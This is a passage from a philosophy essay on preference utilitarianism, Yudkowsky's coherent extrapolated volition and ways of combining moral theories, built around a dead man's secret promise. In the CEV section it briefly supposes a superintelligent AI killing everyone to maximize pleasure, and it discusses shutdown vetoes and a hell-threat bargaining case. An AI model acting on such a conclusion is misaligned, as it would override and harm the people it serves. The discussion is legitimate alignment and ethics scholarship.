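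Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if she could compare different people's utilities, just as a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to uncertain events. Even if he was right, this doesn't tell her which comparison to make. If people's levels of well-being are already comparable, it helps to add a principle of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. This principle implies that everyone's utilities belong on the same scale.

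In Harsanyi's other main argument, the impartial-observer theorem, a rational person chooses as if she had an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes. On the original scales, she expects about 0.33 from X and 0.4 from Y, so she chooses Y. But she must first decide how being Ann with her wish fulfilled compares with being Ben with his, which is the original question again, except that one person now has to answer it.

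One could normalize people's preferences by range, as the uncertain survivor could with his theories, but then someone who cares mildly about everything gets as much influence as someone in desperate need. Another method, which assumes hedonism, counts the smallest changes in pleasure that each person can notice. A more sensitive person then gains more from the same rise in income, which may or may not be fair.

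These problems don't make every comparison arbitrary. If a billionaire buys a winter coat for a homeless girl, he has slightly less money and she is no longer freezing. On almost any sensible scale, her gain outweighs his loss. The choice between X and Y is harder because a small change in the weight given to Ann's preferences reverses the result.

### Mistaken and adapted preferences

Even with a common scale, a preference utilitarian has to decide which preferences to count. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants drug B, although only drug A would help. Harsanyi would count Ron's informed preference, which is for drug A, the drug he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them.

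Harsanyi would also exclude spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day, or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable. But he didn't want to replace people's values with a doctor's. He accepted that Freud had reason to refuse strong painkillers during his very painful last illness, because Freud preferred to think clearly.

This filter requires somebody to estimate informed preferences, which nobody can observe, and the estimate may be wrong. A person's informed preference may also depend on which facts she learns and how she reflects on them, and this difficulty grows when the method covers a whole population. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected that excluding choices people make rashly or in strong excitement made Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to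 liberty.

Heath's worry about liberty is partly answerable, because deciding that a preference doesn't count is different from forcing someone to act against it. Center on Long-Term Risk argues for respecting people's own choices in most cases, because outsiders may misjudge what someone really wants and because power over other people's choices tends to corrupt. But if the theory only adds up informed preferences, it can still favour coercion when these reasons are weak.

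More information does little to change adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to bad circumstances. A girl who has always heard that school is for her brothers may know exactly what schools teach and still not want to go. Daskal suggests that when people fail to recognize their own worth, others may have to give their interests more weight than they themselves do. This seems right about the girl, but it relies on a moral judgement about her worth that the theory can't supply, because the judgement doesn't come from her preferences.

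A stranger example is a pig whose only desire is to be tortured, and whose desire grows stronger while it is in agony. One response is to count the preferences of the parts of its brain that register pain, on the grounds that the pig's overall desire does not fairly represent them. But a woman might refuse a kick in the knee in return for a day at an amusement park, even though most of her neurons would accept the trade. Counting neurons seems to favour kicking her, which Tomasik tentatively rejects because it would violate her liberty.

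### Malice and concern for others

Suppose 1,000 people would enjoy watching a man being humiliated. If each of their preferences has a strength of 1 and his preference to avoid it has a strength of 500, the total favours humiliating him. Excluding uninformed preferences would not change this if the crowd were fully informed, so Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which cannot require us to help one person hurt another.

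Harsanyi's filter is attractive, but it conflicts with the Pareto principle as his theorem uses it. If everyone except one malicious person is indifferent between two prospects, the principle ranks the one he prefers higher. Harsanyi could apply the principle only to preferences that pass the filter, but he would then need a separate moral argument for the filter, because the theorem holds whether or not malicious preferences are included. Hare's treatment of the fanatic avoids this problem by counting every ideal, so a large enough group of fanatics can outweigh everyone else.

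Kind preferences about other people's lives are also a problem. Suppose Ann and Ben each want the last hospital bed with a strength of 10. Ann has five friends who each want her to have it with a strength of 1, and Ben has none. Ann gets the bed by 15 to 10 because she is popular. Ronald Dworkin considered including the friends' preferences a form of double counting.

If preference utilitarianism counted only people's preferences about their own lives, it would exclude a parent's hopes for her child and an environmentalist's wish that a forest survive after her death. This restriction would also weaken Harsanyi's case against hedonism, which relied on the fact that people care about more than their own experiences. It is also hard to decide what belongs to a person's own life. If a guest secretly reads his friend's diary, he violates her preference about something private, even though she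 will never know.

### The wishes of the dead

The dead man on the island will never know what happens to the gold either. Center on Long-Term Risk discusses a similar case, in which a dying grandfather asks that his fortune go to his favourite grandson. Only one relative hears the request, and if she keeps quiet, she will get some of the money and can give it to charity. Tomasik mentions the usual reasons against lying and for a culture that respects dying wishes, but he is also inclined to think that the grandfather's wish counts directly. The grandfather wanted the money to reach his grandson, not just to believe that it would.

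What the survivor should do can depend on whether such wishes count. Suppose the patients' preferences for a new X-ray machine have a total strength of 8, the jockey club members' preferences for the gold have a strength of 3, and the dead man's wish has a strength of 6. Counting his wish favors the club by 9 to 8, while leaving it out favors the hospital by 8 to 3. With a large hospital and many patients, his wish would have to be very strong to change the result.

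Excluding the dead is hard to justify. If a secret betrayal harms a man while he is alive, because he wanted real loyalty, the same betrayal seems to matter after he dies. But including the dead is also a problem, because far more people have died than are alive now, and many had strong wishes about religion, land and the conduct of their descendants. Few people today would let those wishes outweigh the preferences of the living.

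Harsanyi proposed a version of his theory that measures how far a person's life satisfies her present informed preferences, so that she need not keep satisfying desires she has outgrown. On this version, the dead man's wish seems not to count, because he has no present preferences.

Even if the dead man's wish counts, the promise adds nothing to it unless he also wanted his friend to keep his word. Otherwise, the wish would be just as strong if he had told nobody about it. Ross would object that the friend owes the man something because he promised it, and not just because the man wanted it.

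### Finding preferences in physical matter

Hare and Harsanyi started with a list of people who have preferences. Caspar Oesterheld asked how to find the preferences in a world described only in terms of physics. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) represents the world as a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change from one moment to the next according to fixed rules. A structure is any pattern in a finite group of cells. Some structures might be animals, but the description doesn't identify which ones.

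Oesterheld treats a possible utility function *u* as a hypothesis about the goal of a structure *s*, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable the hypothesis is:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(*u*) is the probability of the goal before looking at the structure, and is higher for simpler goals. P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize *u* would choose this structure. If countless other structures would serve the goal equally well, that probability is low, so an animal doesn't count as wanting disorder just because it increases disorder, as nearly everything does.

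Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a small creature. Either it wants warmth, with a prior probability of 20%, or it wants nothing, with a prior probability of 80%. An agent seeking warmth would choose this structure 1% of the time, and an agent with no goal would choose it 0.05% of the time. The probability that the creature wants warmth is then

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.0005 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

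The creature's welfare is the average of the utility functions' scores for the history of the world, weighted by their probabilities. If that history scores 10 for warmth and 0 for the hypothesis that the creature wants nothing, its welfare is about 8.3. To judge the history as a whole, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment:

W = Σ over times Σ over structures Σ over utility functions P(u | s) × u(h)

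Here *h* is the entire history, including what happens after a structure has ceased to exist. So if the formula identifies the dying man's wish correctly, it counts what the survivor does with the gold.

The formula shows which choices an informal statement of the theory leaves open, without settling them. Oesterheld explicitly sets aside the problem of comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The functions *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, yet 2*u* has twice the influence on the sum. Defining P(*s* | *u*) requires a theory of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute, and P(*u*) depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Nobody can compute the result even for a simulated world, and the infinite sums may have no definite total.

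The sum also runs over every finite group of cells. A person and the same person minus one fingernail are separate structures, so it is unclear how many times each person's preferences count. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. A thermostat, for instance, acts somewhat as if it wanted a certain temperature. Tomasik would give it some weight, but so little that he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. That judgement seems sensible, but the formula would not necessarily give the same result.

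Oesterheld's later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, replaces the actual score *u*(*h*) with the score one would expect from the information stored in the agent. His example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. Her welfare now depends on what her memories indicate about the environment, rather than on its actual state, as in the original formula. The dying man's welfare would likewise be the same whatever happened to the gold, because nothing in his brain could reflect what his friend did afterwards.

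### Singer's change of mind

Peter Singer was one of the best-known preference utilitarians, but he later moved towards hedonism. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he explained on the podcast *Rationally Speaking* that his view had become closer to Sidgwick's. He now thinks only consciously experienced events matter, though he includes more than raw pleasure and pain among them. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek also defended objective moral truths, so he no longer relied on Hare's argument from prescriptions.

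Singer's new view, hedonism, avoids some strange results. If aliens wanted above all to compute the digits of pi, a preference utilitarian would have some reason to help them even if they never learned of their success and got no pleasure from it, but a hedonist would not. The change also takes away one of Singer's reasons against killing. He had argued that secretly and painlessly killing a person is wrong because it violates her preference to go on living. As a hedonist, he has to rely on the good experiences she would miss and the effects on other people.

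Tomasik moved in the opposite direction, from hedonism towards preferences, because he came to think morality is about what others want rather than what he would want for them. If he is right, the survivor must at least consider the dead man's wish. If Singer is right, the dead man can no longer gain or lose anything, so the survivor should give the gold to the hospital unless breaking his promise would make the experiences of the living worse overall.

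## Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004 as a goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Like Harsanyi's proposal to add up the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, CEV starts from what better-informed people would want. But it also imagines people improved in other ways, and the AI would act only where their resulting wants agree. By 2004, moral philosophers had been working on similar ideas for decades.

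### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how the act would affect everyone, takes nobody's side and has no passions that could distort his reaction.

Other philosophers asked what an improved version of a particular person would want. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the appeal of this question with a thirsty man who stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns that it contains poison. His later desire seems better than his earlier one. Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test in 1979. A desire is rational if it survives after the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind.

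But a fully informed person may not want what would be good for her uninformed self. Someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows, so she has no wish to. Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what her informed and rational self would want her actual self to want. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this improved self an "Ideal Advisor".

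Michael Smith applied a similar idea to moral reasons in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do, and that such reasons exist only if all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in her circumstances.

### Fred's volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to have box B, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

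To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out what he would want after certain changes. Yudkowsky listed four:

1. He knows more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. He thinks faster or better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.
3. He is more the person he wishes he were.
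4. He has "grown up farther together" with other people, so the extrapolation includes their influence on him and does not imagine him alone in a padded cell.

The third change can remove a desire as well as correct a mistake. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve. Yet he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

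### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures to track them, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

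Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond as soon as he looked in the boxes, so that distance is short. He would need much more persuasion about Steve, so that distance is medium. At a long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves might value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could follow.

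He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. They have no units, so they describe what an extrapolation would have to track but not how to calculate it.

### Agreement and disagreement

Yudkowsky counts extrapolated wishes as coherent when many people's wishes strongly agree, are neither muddled nor spread out, and meet no strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but suppose each person's wish is weighted by its strength, and muddle halves that weight. In a group of 100, 60 people with a muddled wish of strength 1 would count for 30, and 10 people with a clear opposing wish of strength 5 would count for 50, so the minority would prevail.

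An AI following CEV should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If our remote future selves would probably love cheesecake, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

Where people's extrapolated wishes do not agree, the AI should leave their options open. Yudkowsky illustrates this with pizza in a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Nearly everyone would want the AI to protect them from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they would disagree about the best pizza topping, so the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own pizza. One person's preferences can also conflict, as when someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. The AI could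 still help that person in ways such as offering all three at once or simply making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

If hardly anything coheres, the AI should stop safely. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in the required sense, and he thought the programmers must not force an answer. He would let them try a few definitions of "want", but not so many that they could pick the one whose results they liked.

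This caution separates CEV from preference utilitarianism, which ranks any two policies even when people bitterly disagree about them. But leaving people alone is not always neutral. If Ann and Ben both need the last hospital bed, someone has to decide who gets it. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in which two people want different kinds of juice and a helper can bring only one. He suggests favouring whoever minds more and perhaps tossing a coin. That is sensible for juice, but it brings back the problem of comparing how strongly different people want things.

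### Why not a fixed moral code

Yudkowsky objected to giving a powerful AI a list of moral principles, even if its programmers could make it obey them. The programmers might choose the wrong principles and leave no way to correct the mistake. If the ancient Greeks had built such a machine, he suggested, they might have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. People now find it shocking that black Americans once had to sit at the back of the bus, and later generations may be just as shocked by something people consider normal today. A short list would also leave out much of what people value, if he is right that human values are complex.

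He also thought that programmers had no right to more influence than anyone else. To test his own plan, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who honestly wanted to avoid ruining the future. They would never adopt his values, but they might agree to work out what they would want if they were wiser, and to include everyone else in the calculation. He concluded that he should follow the same advice.

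In his later account, Yudkowsky compares this with a dispute between two scientists. One thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would let the other programme his figure into an AI, and both would reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams. But they could agree on an AI that works out the answer from the evidence. The comparison shows why people might accept a method before they know its results. It makes agreement look too easy, though, because people who disagree about morality often lack the shared standards of evidence that scientists have.

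Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point. The AI would ask what humanity wanted, and the answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. He first confused this purpose with the question of what kind of world would be pleasant to live in, and noticed the confusion within two days. He called the essay "already obsolete" in this context, but some readers have taken the remark to mean that he had given up the idea.

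### Doing what is right or permissible

Nick Bostrom discussed CEV in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of "indirect normativity", which means giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. He compared it with two other goals.

The first is moral rightness, in which the AI tries to do what is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Its designers don't have to decide whose wants to include or how far to extrapolate them, and a wicked wish doesn't count for more because many people share it. But if there are no moral truths, the AI has nothing to find, and if there are, acting on them might be terrible for us. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, for instance, the AI might have to kill everyone and rearrange the matter in their bodies to produce as much pleasure as possible.

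The second is moral permissibility, under which the AI does whatever humanity's CEV favours among the morally permissible acts. This protects people better if morality leaves them some freedom to favour their own interests. It offers no protection if a theory like Smart's is true, because then only the acts with the best consequences are permissible.

Yudkowsky replies that programmers have to give an AI a question it can compute, so they can't just tell it to compute what is "right". He thinks a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealized version of herself would want. If so, pursuing moral rightness already involves extrapolating somebody's volition. A moral realist like Huemer would deny this.

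### Advice from a stranger

Rosati doubts that an Ideal Advisor's wishes would have any authority over the person they are supposed to guide. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her Advisor must empathize with them to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

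Murphy (1999) quotes David Sobel's related complaint that the limitations idealization removes help shape our ability to value things at all. For example, someone with unlimited time and patience might not understand why keeping one old friend matters.

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments concern an advisor who knows everything about the person's options. They may not apply to an advisor who knows only as much as the person could learn. Yudkowsky's third change also helps, because it moves a person towards an ideal she already holds. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, similarly answers Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. But neither reply does much to address the case of a woman who has no empathy and doesn't want to acquire any.

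Yudkowsky shared some of this worry. He thought that someone helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky also denied that humanity's CEV would have any moral authority, and said he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. He did, however, give authority to each person's own extrapolated answer, which he said he could only call "the right answer", and Rosati disputes that authority.

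### Which life comes first

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because people may have to live certain lives to judge them. Suppose an advisor has to compare life as a monk with life as a soldier. The monastery may seem peaceful if she has already been a soldier, but dull if she starts there. She could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she would then judge the monastery with a soldier's memories, which she didn't have while she lived there, and recovering all her memories at once might drive her mad.

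Sobel also points out that a person's improved selves at different times may disagree. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 answer both objections with a parliament. An AI could simulate versions of the person that start from different moments and develop in different ways, then let some of them vote and trade. No member would need to live several lives or forget any, though this also means that no member could compare every life. And if most possible lives lead to madness, members chosen at random might well be mad. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think an imperfect answer may be good enough, because CEV is a technique for finding out what people value and not a definition of value.

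In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that opinion to count in favour of giving him heroin. He would rather have an outside judge assess the addict's life using an improved version of his present values. He admits that this still leaves the problem of how such a judge could care about other lives without sharing their desires.

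The order of learning may also matter for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that different starting procedures might lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as the result was a good place to live. This attitude is reasonable for planning a future, but it helps the survivor on the island less if one procedure favours the jockey club and another favours the hospital.

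### Whether people would converge

Yudkowsky expected knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements. He also thought that hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. Two hostile nations each wish the other harm, so their wishes conflict, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other. This seems too optimistic, because hatred also adds up when a million people hate the same small minority. In that case, the argument works only if most of them would stop hating that minority once they knew more.

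Yudkowsky did not assume that extrapolation would make people unselfish. If 80% of people were still selfish after it, they might adopt a rule that lets anyone create conscious beings and torture them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure. He said that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He preferred to let a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off.

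Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether idealized advisors could still rank the options differently. If they could, someone would need a rule for combining their rankings, and would face the same difficulties as a person who treats several moral rules as votes.

Joel Leibo and colleagues go further and reject the idea that people's disagreements hide a common goal. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they stress that people judge behaviour by whether it suits the situation, and behave differently with friends, family and colleagues. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, they criticize the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the idea that rational people in ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and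 look for arrangements that let people live together despite it.

CEV doesn't strictly need this axiom, since the AI may act on a few points of agreement and leave the rest alone. But if people would agree only about avoiding disasters, CEV would rarely help someone with an ordinary moral question. Leibo and colleagues therefore cast more doubt on CEV as a way to settle moral questions than as a way to prevent catastrophes.

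### Whose wants count

Coherent extrapolated volition requires someone to decide whose wants to extrapolate. Seth Baum argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers cannot avoid this decision by leaving it to society. They must first decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them, and different answers can produce very different results.

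Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volition of everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. He would leave out other mammals, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be bizarre and partly because people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them. He would also leave out the dead, because they will not object and the AI can add them later if the living would want to include them.

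Letting the living decide whether to include the dead is convenient but seems unfair to the dead. Yudkowsky also defends his choice as the obvious line that everyone could agree on. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that any line is so obvious. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also drastically reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and officials whose cooperation the project needs.

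The people who build the AI might also fear a selfish majority. Yudkowsky later suggested a procedure for this case:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It extrapolates the volition of those who contributed to the project, which can only accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes if it had unchecked power.
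4. The contributors accept or reject this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down.

If the third step excludes part of someone, she can't easily complain, because that part would have excluded others. But the contributors still get a veto that nobody else has, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that programmers should have no special influence.

### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky still describes CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligent AI, but only for people who are extremely confident they can make the AI pursue it. He considers it far too complicated for a first attempt, and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he again said that trying it first is unworkable.

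In 2023 he added a note to his Arbital account that accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. It concerns a version of Bostrom's parliament in which, if negotiations fail, a lottery makes one member dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, which is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Without an agreement, the others can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

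Everyone else would be better off with a future worth nothing to them than with the hell, so the 1% could demand nearly all the world's resources in return for not creating it. Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to use such a lottery as the fallback. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, is not clever enough to carry out CEV.

### Proposals from 2026

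Some recent writers still think AI should serve people's better selves, but limit who decides what those selves want. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish, but warn that this can easily become paternalism. They think a person may authorize a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her deeper goals, but nobody else should set those goals for her. For instance, a smoker could ask an AI to help him quit. This avoids part of Rosati's objection because the person chooses the ideal herself, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know which goals to choose.

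Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose fixed limits instead. They think that even coherent preferences often damage societies, so AI developers should not simply combine them. An AI should aim to be competent at solving people's problems, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. It may adapt to people's values only within those limits. For example, it could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

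Kazeev and Phan argue that these standards express what people want from an AI when they think about it carefully. Their list is short and much easier to test than an extrapolated volition. But it is also a fixed code of the kind Yudkowsky warned against, and the proposal has no automatic way to change it if people would reject part of it after further reflection.

### What CEV would need for the promise

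Extrapolating the island survivor's own volition would require a detailed model of his mind as well as the facts about the hospital and the jockey club. The model would have to predict whether he would regret breaking his word and what kind of man he wishes he were. He might believe, like Smart, that the hospital should have the gold, and still want to be a man who keeps his promises. If small differences in what he learned first would change his answer, the extrapolation would produce a spread of answers instead of a single verdict.

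Humanity's CEV would produce a verdict only if people's extrapolated wishes largely agreed about secret promises to the dead. The dead man's wish would not count directly, because he is no longer alive, although the living might want the AI to respect it. The living might also agree that dying people should be able to trust their friends but disagree about this hoard of gold. Even strong agreement might not lead the AI to intervene, because Yudkowsky thought humanity would do better to choose a few general background rules than to have an AI manage the details of people's lives.

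Nobody can carry out either calculation today. The survivor can only guess what he would want if he knew a little more and had thought a little longer. To do this, he can find out about the hospital, take time to think, talk to people he trusts and ask which choice he would later wish he had made. If he expects to be ashamed of breaking his word even after seeing the patients the new machine has helped, he has some reason to think that his volition is to keep it.

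## How the methods combine and conflict

The survivor could apply every method described so far and conclude from some that the gold should go to the jockey club and from others that it should go to the hospital. But philosophers have also used one method to justify another, or kept different methods for different occasions, and Derek Parfit argued that three leading moral theories agree when stated properly.

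### Utilitarianism as the completion of common sense

Sidgwick thought ordinary moral rules were too vague to be self-evident, but he did not want utilitarians to discard them. He described the morality of common sense as already "unconsciously Utilitarian". Utilitarianism supports the usual rules and most of the usual exceptions. When the rules don't settle a question, because two duties conflict or two people interpret the same rule differently, people argue about which answer would do more good, even if they think the rule needs no proof.

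The same hypothesis explains why people expect different virtues from different people. They want more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and they don't expect a diplomat to be candid or a shopkeeper to point out the defects of his goods. It also explains some differences between societies. Sidgwick took an example from the philosopher Dugald Stewart, who observed that societies with little commerce, where the typical lender profits from a neighbour's desperation, tend to condemn lending at interest.

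The further back Sidgwick looked, the less people seemed to connect morality with general happiness. He therefore called utilitarianism "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality", and did not claim that people had worked out their moral rules by calculating consequences. He also did not claim that utilitarianism always agrees with those rules, because then nobody would have a practical reason to adopt it. He compared adopting it to replacing trained instinct and rules of thumb in a craft with a technique based on science.

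This gives someone who trusts common sense a good reason to let utilitarianism settle questions that common sense leaves open, but a weaker reason to let it overrule a clear conviction. Ross would also expect keeping promises to do good most of the time, but he denied that this is the whole reason to keep them. A general correlation between keeping promises and doing good can't show that he was wrong. To test his view, we have to look at cases where keeping a promise would not do the most good, such as the island, where common sense seems to side with Ross.

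Sidgwick also recognized a third method, egoism, in which each person pursues his own greatest happiness. He thought duty and self-interest usually coincide in any tolerable society, but admitted that experience can't prove they always do. If the survivor could have kept the gold without being caught, keeping it would still have been wrong according to both common sense and utilitarianism, but Sidgwick had no proof that it would have been irrational.

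### Two levels of moral thinking

Hare derived a form of utilitarianism from the logic of "ought", but he thought people should reason as utilitarians only some of the time. In *Moral Thinking* he distinguished two levels. At the intuitive level, a person follows fairly simple principles that she learned as a child, such as keeping promises, and feels guilty if she breaks them. At the critical level, she works out which act best satisfies everyone's preferences. She uses critical thinking to choose the principles worth teaching, and to decide what to do when two of them conflict or a case is very unusual.

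Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical level. His "proles", at the other extreme, can only follow intuitions. He thought everyone is a mixture of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill had already conceded that people generally can't do the calculations utilitarianism calls for, and he relied on secondary principles drawn from long experience.

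Following a rule can have better results than judging each case, even for someone whose judgement is usually right. Suppose a woman will be tempted to break 100 promises during her life. In 5 cases breaking the promise would do 10 units more good than keeping it, and in the other 95 it would do 10 units less. If she judges each case correctly 80% of the time, she rightly breaks 4 promises, which gains 40 units, and wrongly breaks 19, which loses 190. She would do more good by keeping every promise. Judging case by case is better than always keeping her promises only if she is right more than 95% of the time.

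This also gives Hare an answer to imagined cases in which utilitarianism seems monstrous. Our intuitions developed in ordinary life, so they may well be wrong about a case invented to challenge a theory. He could say that the survivor's reluctance to break his word shows that he was well brought up, but not that breaking it would be wrong.

Bernard Williams objected that one person can't keep the two levels of thinking separate. Someone who is really disposed to keep promises sees the dying man's trust as itself a reason. At the critical level, he regards that disposition as a device that produces good results by making him see things that way. Williams thought he couldn't fully believe both at once, or set aside his feelings about promises while he examined their usefulness. If he could set them aside easily, they were probably not firm enough to produce those results.

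One could instead divide the levels between people, so that a few thinkers calculate and everyone else follows the rules. Sidgwick accepted that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Williams called this arrangement "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that rules people who don't know its reasons.

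Hare thought that people do combine the levels, and he seems right about many cases. A mother can know that children do better when their parents love them and still love hers for their own sake. But Williams's objection is stronger in the island case. The survivor has all the time he needs for critical thinking and nobody will find out what he did, so under Hare's theory he seems to have reason to set his habit aside in exactly the kind of case where other people most need him to keep it.

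### Switching according to effort and stakes

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers a psychological theory of how people do think, whereas Hare's division was a proposal about how they should. On this theory, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests would be for everyone affected to negotiate. That is usually impractical, so people use substitutes that take less effort.

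People can imagine a negotiation instead of holding one. A hungry office worker who wonders whether she may take a granola bar from a colleague's desk asks herself what the colleague would say. Similarly, a doctor may operate on an unconscious crash victim because the victim would presumably agree. Levine and colleagues call this virtual bargaining. People can also universalize, which amounts to imagining an agreement about a general rule. The easiest substitute for negotiation is to apply a rule that earlier agreements, real or imagined, have produced.

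An agreement differs from the utilitarian ideal because each side has to gain something. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree to it. The Nash bargaining solution gives them five each, which maximizes the product of their gains (5 × 10 = 50) but lowers the total to $15. Levine and colleagues think most people would find this split fairer.

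They use the same contrast to explain promises. Someone who cared only about total welfare would break a promise whenever others gained more than the recipient lost. In ordinary morality, a promise holds unless both people agree to drop it, or would agree if they could discuss it. Sidgwick called such rules unconsciously utilitarian, but this is a rival explanation of them, so the rules' usefulness is not clear evidence for his view.

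The theory predicts that people will abandon a rule for a more laborious method when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain from a new bargain. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes on 200 people in four groups of 50.

In one story, ten patients are waiting at an urgent care centre. Their symptoms range from low to medium severity in one version and from medium to high in the other, and in both versions the first in line is not the most seriously ill. In the second story, a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten of his neighbours' front doors blue. Participants rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

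| Act | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

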